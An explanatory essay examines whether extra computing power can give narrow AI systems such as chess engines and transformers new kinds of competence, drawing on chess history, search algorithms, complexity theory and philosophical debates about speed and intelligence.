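# Whether more computing power can give a narrow AI system new kinds of competence

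## Narrow systems, computing power and kinds of competence

A narrow AI system is a program whose designers fixed its inputs, its possible actions and its measure of success for a single task. Chess engines are the oldest and best-studied example. An engine takes in a board position and puts out a legal move, and its success is measured only by the result of the game. Engines play better on faster computers, but people disagree about whether more speed, memory, search or training could give a narrow system a new kind of competence or only more of the competence it already had.

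In the 1990s, the chess engine Rebel 6.0 ran on a Pentium 90 and examined about 90,000 positions for each move. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the forum writer hippke (2021) ran it on a modern server processor at a setting of about 17.5 million positions a move, roughly 200 times the computation. The program was the same apart from an adaptor for the modern interface. It played better, by 274 rating points on hippke's estimate. Observers who agree on every fact about the experiment could still disagree about whether this competence is new. Some would say that the old Rebel is doing more calculations, and others that a player that finds combinations it used to miss is, in the sense that matters in a game, a different player. The answer depends partly on what "new" means.

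### Design and resources

A system's *design* consists of how it represents a position, which actions it has, its search rule, its learning rule and its objective. Its *resources* are whatever an operator can increase without changing that design.

Processor speed, memory and training computation have different effects. A faster processor on its own only produces the same result sooner. Under a chess clock, it gives the engine a larger *search budget*, the number of positions the engine examines before it moves. A processor ten times faster has about the same effect as ten times the thinking time on the old machine. Memory lets the engine keep results it has already worked out. Training computation matters only for programs that learn, which classical engines do not.

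Historical records of chess programs tend to mix the effects of design and computing power. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and in 2008 its top rating jumped by about four years' worth of ordinary progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association had moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB, and at the same time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had overtaken the old leader. Both changes seem to have contributed, but the rating list alone doesn't show how much each one did. The open-source engine Stockfish has also changed in ways unrelated to hardware. In version 16.1 its developers removed the handwritten rules for scoring a position and left the scoring entirely to neural networks, and in version 19, from 2026, they changed the network architecture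 again. Comparing Rebel on a Pentium with Stockfish on a current machine therefore measures the combined effect of redesign and computing power.

Network size is a borderline case between giving a system more resources and building a new system. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and an engineer can often double the number of weights by editing one line of a settings file. This leaves the learning rule and the objective unchanged, as adding a resource would. But a larger network can represent functions that a smaller one cannot, and the engineer normally has to train it from scratch. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) treated network size and training computation as separate quantities. They built a family of game-playing networks, each with three hidden layers but with exponentially increasing widths, and held search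 at 300 steps a move for all of them. It seems reasonable to count size as a resource where a design allows for it, but an unexpected ability in a larger network is weaker evidence about raw computing power than the same ability from a longer search would be.

### How a classical engine chooses a move

Claude Shannon set out the classical method of computer chess before any computer could play a full game. From any position, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply to another, and so on until somebody wins or the game is drawn. These possible continuations form a *game tree*. An engine that could follow every branch to its end and work backward would play perfect chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side in a game, which gives some 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked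 one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move. This design would therefore play perfectly only with unlimited resources, and every real engine falls far short of that.

The engine therefore looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting position is with an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores a position without looking further. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. A rule like this makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead until the other side recaptures, so engines play out pending captures before they score.

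*Minimax* turns the scores into a choice. The engine assumes that it will always pick the move with the highest score and that its opponent will always pick the reply with the lowest. A tiny tree from Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, is enough to show this:

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

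If the engine plays A, the opponent answers with A1, so A is worth 3. The engine then turns to B and finds that the reply B1 scores 2. The opponent can therefore keep B's value at 2 or less, whatever B2 is worth, so the engine plays A without scoring B2.

This shortcut is *alpha-beta pruning*. The engine carries two numbers down the tree: alpha, the best score it has secured so far, and beta, the lowest score the opponent can hold it to. Once alpha equals or exceeds beta, the remaining replies at that point cannot affect the decision, so the engine skips them. The result is always the same as with full minimax, but the saving depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four replies. In Plaat's example of ten moves per position and a depth of six, an engine with ideal ordering scores about a thousand final positions instead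 of a million, so it can look twice as far ahead for the same work.

Memory helps an engine order moves well. The engine searches one step deep, then two, then three, and starts each pass with the moves that came out best in the previous one (*iterative deepening*). It stores the results in a *transposition table*, which also lets it avoid analysing a position twice when different orders of moves lead to it. Plaat's figures imply that a program examining 100,000 positions a second would fill 1.8 GB in a three-minute search if it kept everything.

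At 30 legal moves per position, plain minimax needs 30 times the work for each further half-move (a move by one side), so a computer 200 times faster can search about 1.5 half-moves deeper. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, the factor falls to the square root of 30, about 5.5, and the same speedup adds about three half-moves. Actual engines also discard unpromising moves by rules of thumb, so they gain more than that. The evaluation function at the bottom of the tree stays the same.

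### How an AlphaZero-type program chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, replaces both halves of this scheme. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, which starts with no chess knowledge except the rules. A single neural network takes in the position and outputs a *policy*, which is a probability for each possible move, and a *value*, which is an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

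The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. It consists of many short trips down the game tree, 800 per move during training. Each trip starts from the current position and at every step follows a move that combines a high probability from the policy, a good average value from earlier trips and a low number of visits so far. When the trip reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network scores it, and that score goes into the running average of every move on the path. After the last trip the program picks its move by the visit counts. (The name comes from older versions that finished each trip by playing random moves to the end of the game. The value estimate has taken over that job.)

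AlphaZero averages scores where a classical engine takes maxima and minima. In the tree above, visiting A1 and A2 equally often would give move A an average of 4.5, which is too high. But the search also picks the opponent's moves in the opponent's interest, so most visits go to A1 and the average falls toward 3. Silver and colleagues argue for averaging when a neural network supplies the scores, because a network occasionally makes large errors. Minimax passes the largest of these to the top of the tree, while averaging tends to cancel them out. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time, so it relied on the network to choose which positions to examine.

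The network starts with random weights and improves by *self-play*, in games against itself:

1. The program plays a game, using the search to choose the moves for both sides.
2. The rules determine the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. For positions from these games, the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

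4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss penalises a value estimate $v$ that differs from the game's actual result. The second penalises a policy $\mathbf{p}$ that differs from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities produced by the search. The third keeps the weights small. The second term matters most here because search usually improves on the network's first guess. Training moves $\mathbf{p}$ toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and a better $\mathbf{p}$ then makes the next search better. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network.

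Whether extra computing power goes to search or training matters for the distinction between design and resources. More search leaves AlphaZero's weights unchanged, just as a faster computer left Rebel's evaluation function unchanged. More training changes the weights, while the learning rule stays fixed. Someone who reads a classical engine's source code can know how it will reach its answers at any speed, but someone who reads AlphaZero's code can know how the network will learn and little about what it will have learned.

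### What a rating measures

Chess players and programmers measure strength on the *Elo* scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point rating lead should score about 76 percent, because $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$ is about 0.76. A 400-point lead gives 91 percent. Ratings only measure differences between players in the same pool of opponents, so an engine's rating on a computer list does not translate directly into a human rating.

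A 200-point Elo gain could come from deeper search or from a better understanding of endgames, and the rating would be the same in either case. Elo ratings can show that more resources made a program stronger, but not whether they gave it a new kind of competence.

### Three tests for a new kind of competence

The phrase "a new kind of competence" covers at least three different claims, and each needs its own test.

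A system shows *new behaviour* when it does something it never did at lower computing budgets. This is the easiest test to pass. Shannon remarked that his machine would play "brilliantly" up to its limits, and would readily give up its queen if the payoff fell within the depth it could search. If the payoff lies five half-moves away, the machine starts making the sacrifice when its search depth rises from four half-moves to five, and a spectator would see a new talent. However, a tester should ask for a describable type of play, because almost any increase in depth will change some individual move.

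A system passes the *new mechanism* test if it reaches its answers by a different internal process. The queen-sacrificing machine fails because it runs the same minimax over the same evaluation function, one level deeper. A learning system could pass. For example, a network might do little more than count pieces early in training, and later work out the next few moves within its own layers. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether this happens, because good play alone wouldn't show it. Stockfish's switch to neural evaluation did change the mechanism, but its programmers made the change, so it is no evidence of what resources can do.

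A competence has *new reach* if it works outside the task for which the designers built the system. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the generality belongs to the learning method rather than to any trained network. The chess network's output has slots for 4,672 chess moves and none for dropping a captured piece back on the board, as shogi allows. A trained chess network could therefore pass the test of new mechanism and still fail this one completely, however long the training went on.

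There are three views on what more resources can do for a narrow system. The first is that they only extend what it already does, so even startling new behaviour comes from the same procedure carried further. The second is that a large enough increase in resources produces a different kind of ability. This view can appeal to people who have faced a strong chess engine. AI Impacts notes that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, said he sometimes saw deep intelligence in its moves. The third is that the learning method and the breadth of the task, rather than the amount of computing power, decide whether extra resources produce a better specialist or a *general learner*, a system trained on many kinds of task or data that can take on tasks its designers never listed.

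## The view that more resources give only more of the same

People who think that computing power only extends what a system can already do often argue from animals. In his talk *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog with an enormously accelerated mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind with a faster clock, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something beyond that and which he couldn't describe precisely. He still thought speed alone could be an advantage, and had little doubt that a person imprisoned at home who thought a million times faster than their captors would eventually find a way out.

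Vinge expected his audience to answer no. Speed makes a thought arrive sooner, but it doesn't help if the dog would never have the thought. The example does mix two resources, though. A sped-up dog in an ordinary world has more time to think between events, much like a chess engine with a larger search budget. A thousand years of living also gives the dog a thousand years of experience to learn from, which is closer to extra training. The intuition that the dog stays a dog seems safer for extra thinking time than for extra experience.

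Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question on the Extropians mailing list, which was for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs*, separating qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He wrote that speeding up a mind increases only the second, so a dog copied into a computer would remain a dog "even if it lives for millennia".

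Hal Finney (1997) applied the same idea to people. He had argued on the list a year earlier that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He also suggested giving an average person hard problems from the Mensa tests and unlimited time. This is a good experimental design because it holds the mind fixed and varies only the time, but Finney had no results.

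Sandberg's distinction between quantitative and qualitative gains is hard to maintain in chess. Rebel on a modern processor examines more positions per move, which is a quantitative gain, and it also finds better moves, which is a qualitative one by his definition. The same will happen wherever a system can reach a good solution by checking enough candidates. So the view has to be that speed can improve the quality of answers, but some answers are beyond the reach of a given method at any speed.

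Bostrom drew a similar line in his later work. In *FAQ*, a set of draft answers about superintelligence, Bostrom (1998) called a human-like mind on a faster clock "weak" superintelligence and a qualitatively superior one "strong", though he added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. He also repeated that no speedup would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human's. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he replaced these terms with *speed superintelligence*, which does what a human mind does but faster, and *quality superintelligence*, which manages intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. He also described a collective kind, made of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains why he thought the difference might matter less in the long run. The kinds have different "direct reach", since each is suited to different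 tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others. For example, a fast enough human might design a better mind. This route requires the ability to design other systems, which a chess engine lacks.

### The limit of a design

The dog is an intuition, and nobody has a specification of a dog. For a chess program the specification exists, so people who hold the view can replace the intuition with an argument. Call what a design would do with unlimited resources the *limit of the design*. The argument then goes as follows:

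1. A design fixes what a system takes in, what it can put out and how it gets from one to the other. Extra resources change none of these.
2. With unlimited resources, an exhaustive chess search plays perfect chess and does nothing else.
3. Whatever the search can do on a finite budget, it can also do with unlimited resources.
4. Therefore, no finite budget lets the search do anything except play chess, well or badly.

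Chess is far too large for anyone to watch this happen, but noughts and crosses is small enough. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer can follow every game to its end. Suppose that a program uses plain minimax and scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and everything else, including an unfinished game, as 0. As its search depth grows, it acquires new habits:

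| Depth in half-moves | What the program starts to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes a line when it already has two squares of it |
| 2 | Blocks a line that the opponent is about to complete |
| 3 | Makes two threats at once, so that the opponent can block only one |
| 4 | Avoids moves that let the opponent make two threats at once |
| 9 | Sees every game from the empty board to its end |

Raising the search depth from three half-moves to four, a change of one number in the code, shows how such a habit appears. Suppose the opponent holds two opposite corners, the program holds the centre, and it is the program's turn. At depth three, the search finds no danger in taking a third corner. The program threatens a line, the opponent blocks by taking the last corner, the program moves again, and nobody has won. At depth four, the search also includes the opponent's next move, which wins because the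 block created two open lines and the program could close only one. The program therefore scores the corner −1 and an edge square 0, and plays on the edge.

That position has six empty squares, so searching a seventh half-move ahead would make no difference. From the empty board, the search is complete at nine half-moves. Every opening move then scores 0, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A computer a billion times faster would compute the same scores sooner.

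By the tests from the previous section, the program showed new behaviour several times but never used a new mechanism or gained new reach. So the limit argument is strong about reach but doesn't rule out new behaviour. A faster engine does "more of the same" in that it follows the same procedure, but its opponents may face very different play.

The premise that unlimited resources preserve every ability a program has on a finite budget is also questionable. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program rates the centre and an edge equally as opening moves, because both lead to a draw. A shallower program that favours the centre might set more problems for a careless human. Similarly, a perfect chess program that judged moves only by their theoretical result would rate a dull draw and a draw full of traps equally. Some practical skill can therefore be lost with unlimited resources. The conclusion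 doesn't depend on this premise, however, because a program that can output only legal chess moves has that restriction at every budget.

"Unlimited" computing power should mean "as much as the task needs", because infinite speed would be a new kind of power. In a later message to the list, Bostrom (1997) described an infinitely fast computer connected to an ordinary PC. The fast computer could run any program and send the PC a message if the program stopped. If no message had arrived after one second, the program would run forever. The two machines together would solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding for every program whether it ever stops, which Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can solve. Chess doesn't require infinite speed, since the game is finite and some enormous but finite budget already reaches the limit.

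More importantly, the argument shows that resources cannot take a system past the limit of its design, but how far away that limit is depends on the design. Anyone can work out the limit of an exhaustive chess search from its rules. The limit of a program that learns is much harder to work out from its source code. For a procedure that searches through all possible programs, as universal search and the theoretical agent AIXI do, the limit is hardly narrow.

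### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the same idea precise for the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, and the last layer supplies the next token. Engineers fix the number of layers in a standard transformer when they build it. A longer input therefore increases the work done in parallel but not the number of steps done in sequence.

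In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC$^0$. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, while the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A component's output can depend on how many of its inputs are on, so it can, for instance, switch on when most of them are. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the network stores its numbers with modest precision, and *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. The limit comes from the parallelism that made transformers successful by suiting them to massive training runs. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any design with that advantage to face similar restrictions.

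In one shuffling game, someone puts five different cups in a row and rearranges them $n$ times, and the player has to name the final order. A person can do this with very little memory by updating the current order after each shuffle. Problems that a reader with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one pass from left to right are known as *regular languages*. The cup game is among the hardest of these, and it lies outside TC$^0$ unless a widely believed conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail once the list of shuffles is long enough, whatever its weights are and however fast its processor is.

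Making the network wider, so that each layer does more at once, helps surprisingly little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC$^0$ even if its width grows as a power of the input's length. They also trained networks on a version of the cup game, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, and measured the longest sequence that each network could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. One group of networks had the same width and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The fitted curves were

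$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ the width and $n$ the length of the sequence. About five extra layers double the length that a network can follow, while doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. On these curves a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 manages about 23 shuffles, and one with 24 layers manages about 313. To get from 23 to 313 by width alone would take a width of several hundred trillion. That is an extrapolation far beyond the networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between the two resources is plain enough.

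### When the output feeds back in

The results so far support the view that more resources give only more of the same. But instead of answering in one pass, a language model can write intermediate text, read it back and continue, a method known as *chain of thought*. The weights stay the same, and only the number of steps grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much these extra steps add.

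In the cup game, the transformer reads the list of shuffles and writes down the order of the cups after the first shuffle. At the next step it reads that order, looks back at the list for the second shuffle, and writes the new order. The written order serves as the memory that the transformer lacked when it had only one pass. This method takes about one step per shuffle, and no step is hard.

Merrill and Sabharwal extended this trick to Turing machines. A *Turing machine* is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and despite its simplicity it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. At each step the transformer writes down what changed on the tape, and it recovers the contents of any square by looking up the latest change there. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with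 $t(n)$ intermediate steps on inputs of length $n$, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ for those that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. If $t(n)$ can be any power of $n$, both ends of the formula become the class P, which contains every problem that a conventional computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input's length. The middle must then be P too. In between, the power of the same design depends on how many steps it may take:

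| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, including the cup game |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The entry for $\log n$ steps comes from the 2025 paper, which tightened a bound from 2023. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer, and the gaps between the classes depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Still, the general picture has held up. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates it alongside a result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need about one layer per step.

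Feedback can also happen inside the neural network. In the 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly. To test whether a path connects two points in a graph, such a transformer first records which pairs have a direct link. On each pass it then connects $i$ to $j$ if it has already connected $i$ to some $k$ and $k$ to $j$. The length of the paths it can detect doubles with each pass, so ten passes are enough for a graph of about 1,000 points. The number of passes grows only as $\log n$ for a graph of $n$ points, yet the transformer solves a problem that probably lies outside TC$^0$.

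The same construction shows how little the limit restricts transformers on inputs of ordinary size. It needs $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for a network of $n$ points, so a standard transformer with 32 layers can handle networks of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers can handle about two billion. In these theorems, "cannot compute" means "cannot compute for every length of input", and a large enough fixed neural network can do the computation for any particular length.

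Both sides can correctly cite these results. A single pass stays in TC$^0$ at any processor speed and any feasible width, which supports the view that more resources give only more of the same. But with only more steps, the same weights go from TC$^0$ to P, which opponents can call a clear change in kind. Extra steps change what the system can compute because the design lets the output of one step become the input of the next. In terms of the limit argument, a transformer that can write output of any length has a much higher limit than one that must answer immediately, even if their weights are identical.

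Chess engines feed results back into later computation only in restricted ways. The theorems concern inputs of growing length, so they apply to a board of 64 squares only by analogy. A classical engine's transposition table carries results forward, but only in a format that its programmers fixed. AlphaZero's search calls its network thousands of times, but each call takes only a board position and returns only a policy and a value. The network therefore cannot store a plan for a later call to use, and more search adds calls without expanding the kind of information each can return.

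### The universality objection

Bostrom's message about the dogs also contained an objection to the whole view. A *universal* Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, and a person with enough paper, time and patience can imitate one by hand. According to Church's thesis, which is widely accepted, Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure, including whatever a superintelligence does. A person who ran the right program fast enough would then be a superintelligence. If that is correct, universal systems differ only in speed and memory, and Vinge's strong superhumanity is only a faster form of weak superhumanity.

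Bostrom argued that, with enough computing power, even dog brains could run a "universal intelligence algorithm" or a simulation of a human genius. He proposed training twenty poodles to answer coloured lights with a push of the paw, so that each push performs one basic operation of a Turing machine. Their brains would then be copied into an enormous computer, where the dogs would run up and down a virtual tape with the instructions written along its side. The majority's answer would count each time, in case some dogs got bored, and the dissenters would get a virtual electric shock.

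Finney replied that Bostrom had assumed the superintelligent program already exists, when the interesting question is how difficult it would be to create. Once it exists, a computer can run it far better than a pack of poodles can. Finney also argued that the dogs themselves would not be superintelligent, since the intelligence would belong to the thing they were simulating. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) made the same point more bluntly, saying that the program is intelligent or not regardless of who carries out its operations.

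Bostrom (1997) conceded this about the dogs the next day, but not about people. Finney had asked whether a person who thought a million times faster, using only "his own native reasoning powers", would be a superintelligence. Bostrom answered yes, provided that someone had first taught the person a universal intelligence algorithm. He suspected that such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope and that nobody had found it because it would be too inefficient to use. He may be right, but teaching the person an algorithm changes the program as well as the speed. Finney had asked only about speed, and Bostrom's proviso suggests that speed alone wouldn't be enough.

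The physicist David Deutsch gives universality a larger role in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any other being can, so an alien or a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. This contradicts Vinge's view of minds above the human level. Deutsch doesn't count chess engines as universal explainers, and he thinks a faster computer wouldn't turn them into one, because that would take a different program rather than more hardware.

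The objection fails for narrow systems because it confuses the processor with the program running on it. The processor under a chess engine is universal, apart from its finite memory, and could also run a shogi program or a language model. The engine is just one program, and it has no instruction to replace itself with another. A faster processor makes the engine faster, but it remains a chess engine. Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar warning about transformers. They prove that for each problem in P, some setting of a transformer's weights solves it, but they caution that this doesn't imply that training will find that setting.

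Finding a program can be far harder than running it. Suppose the desired program is only 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of that length, or roughly $10^{301}$. Each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search, so a computer a million times faster can search strings only about 20 bits longer in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Human programmers and learning algorithms do much better than blind search, but they do so because of their methods, which are part of the design.

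Finney (1996), in *Infinitely fast computer*, imagined that a genie gives a typical programmer a machine with infinite memory that finishes every computation instantly, and asked how hard it would then be to write a superintelligent program. William Kitchen (1996) was optimistic and proposed a group of competing programs that would evolve by themselves. Robin Hanson (1996) answered that nobody really knew what a superintelligent program would look like or how to recognise one. Infinite speed would let the programmer try any number of candidate programs, but the programmer would still need a test to tell which ones were superintelligent.

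Evolution seems to offer a way around this, because it produced human minds without anyone knowing what to look for. John Clark (1996), in *Infinitely fast computer*, suggested simulating it. Brent Allsop (1998) used evolution to challenge the dog example, since the primordial soup was less intelligent than any dog yet gave rise to both dogs and people. But evolution copies organisms with changes and then starts again from the copies, so the designs change over many generations, whereas a sped-up dog keeps the same brain. Bostrom (1997) doubted that a simulation would reliably work. He estimated that there are roughly $10^{18}$ habitable planets, and intelligent life is known on only one of them, so nobody can say how lucky the Earth was.

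For chess, the test that Hanson missed is easy to write: play games and keep the program that wins the most. But a search through all possible programs with that test might return either a brilliant general mind that enjoys chess or a huge table listing a perfect move for every position, and the game results would be the same.

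## The view that enough quantity becomes quality

Some people judge competence only by results. On this view, a system that calculates enough can gain a new ability even with the same program. The best-known example is a pawn move by a chess computer.

### The pawn that Deep Blue offered

On 10 February 1996, in Philadelphia, Garry Kasparov lost the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 100 million positions a second. During the game, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily capture it. The move broke up his pawns and opened the board. Writing in Time magazine, Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but his instincts told him that it probably would, and would have the better position too. Chess players call this kind of assessment *positional judgement*. Kasparov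 thought computers lacked it because they chose their moves mainly by counting the pieces left at the end of each calculation, but in this game he sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the table.

He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line up to the recovery of the pawn, six moves on, so in its calculations the pawn was never lost. Three weeks after the match, Deep Blue's builders said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine looked at all possible moves to a depth of twelve half-moves and followed some lines further. This fits his account, since six moves by each player are twelve half-moves.

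The story doesn't quite prove that search depth produced the move. Deep Blue's program also contained a good deal of chess knowledge, which might have led it to offer the pawn even with a shallower search. Testing this would require running the same program on the same position with smaller search budgets.

The slogan comes from a Time columnist, who reported Kasparov as saying that with Deep Blue "quantity had become quality". Kasparov doesn't use the phrase in his own essay. He asks whether a move is intelligent if the computer makes it for completely different reasons from a human player's, and leaves the question open. The columnist went much further, comparing Deep Blue to the brain, in which enough neurons of the kind that fire in lemmings and squid somehow add up to a thought, and predicting that more computing power would eventually let the machine win 6–0.

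Kasparov won three of the remaining five games and drew two by avoiding positions that gave the computer a concrete goal to calculate toward. Without a way to win material or attack the king, he wrote, it "drifts planlessly". In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. The computer could no longer match the position to its database, so it started calculating and found no good plan, whereas a human would have ignored the change and carried on.

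These games are better evidence than the first one, because the builders had been very cautious about changing the program during the match. Nearly the same machine seemed to have positional judgement in one game and to lack it in the others. Calculation found an advantage if it turned into material within about twelve half-moves, but for slower advantages Deep Blue depended on its evaluation function. The grandmaster Michael Rohde had already pointed to that weakness. In a recording included in NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026), he explains that the machine could see all the possibilities but had trouble telling whether one position was slightly better than another.

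Kasparov has never drawn the columnist's conclusion. In an article drawing on his book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov (2017) wrote that Deep Blue "didn't understand chess, or even know it was playing chess", though it played very well. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI." But in an interview with the journalist Damir Marusic, which Skai ran in Greek as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, he said computing power is not enough. When Marusic asked whether recent progress had changed his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, Kasparov replied that the last six months had increasingly confirmed it.

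### Judging a competence by what it does

There is a reasonable argument for the slogan despite Kasparov's doubts. Positional judgement is a way of coping with limited calculation. A human player worries about broken pawns because they tend to lead to a loss of material later, usually further ahead than the player can calculate. A machine that can calculate far enough to find the loss doesn't need the warning sign. A pocket calculator can multiply without having learned the times tables. Likewise, if positional judgement means the ability to choose moves whose benefits arrive much later, then any process that reliably chooses such moves has it.

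The philosopher van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, defended a version of this view after Kasparov lost the rematch. He accepted that Kasparov and Deep Blue had different thought processes, but held that both were thinking about their moves, "and the outcome is the same". However, he argued that no machine could play well by search alone, and considered the rules of thumb that experts had built into Deep Blue even more important than its speed. He also pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, so in the terms used earlier, he was defending a real competence with no new reach.

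The weak point in the argument is the word "reliably". Calculation replaces judgement only where the payoff lies within the search depth, and the computation needed grows rapidly with depth. Even with ideally ordered alpha-beta, each further move by both sides multiplies the work by about 30. Going from six moves to ten would take $30^4$, or 810,000, times as much computation. The Time columnist credited Kasparov with a feel for the shape of a game 20 moves ahead. An exhaustive search to that depth would take $30^{14}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$, times as much computation as a six-move search. Engines that discard unpromising moves need far less computation, but they depend on good rules for deciding what to discard.

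So a supporter can fairly say that Deep Blue had the competence in some positions and would have had it in more with a faster processor. By the three tests, the behaviour is new but the mechanism that produces it is old. Whether this counts as a change in quality depends on whether one cares about the moves or about how the machine finds them.

### More is different

Supporters of the view can also appeal to physics. Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different* is about how large collections of simple parts behave in ways that the parts do not. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but he denied that one could therefore work out the rest of science from those laws. He wrote that "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary" at each level of size and complexity, and that psychology is therefore not applied biology.

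Anderson's main mechanism is *broken symmetry*. The laws that govern atoms treat every location in space alike, but in a crystal the atoms settle into a regular grid, which makes some locations special. Such changes become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts, but that limit is a very good approximation for everyday objects. Anderson closed with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and with a conversation in which Fitzgerald tells Hemingway that the rich are different from us and Hemingway answers, "Yes, they have more money." The conversation is apocryphal, according to *Money and more is different* (2020), but it illustrates the disagreement about chess engines, which is also about whether having more of something makes a difference in kind.

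Anderson's essay shows that quantity can become quality, but not that this happens in any particular system. A crystal forms because its atoms act on one another, and adding atoms adds interactions. In a minimax search, an extra position only adds a score for the program to compare with others as it works back up the tree. The analogy with crystals seems more promising for neural networks, whose many parts affect one another and change during training.

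### The bitter lesson

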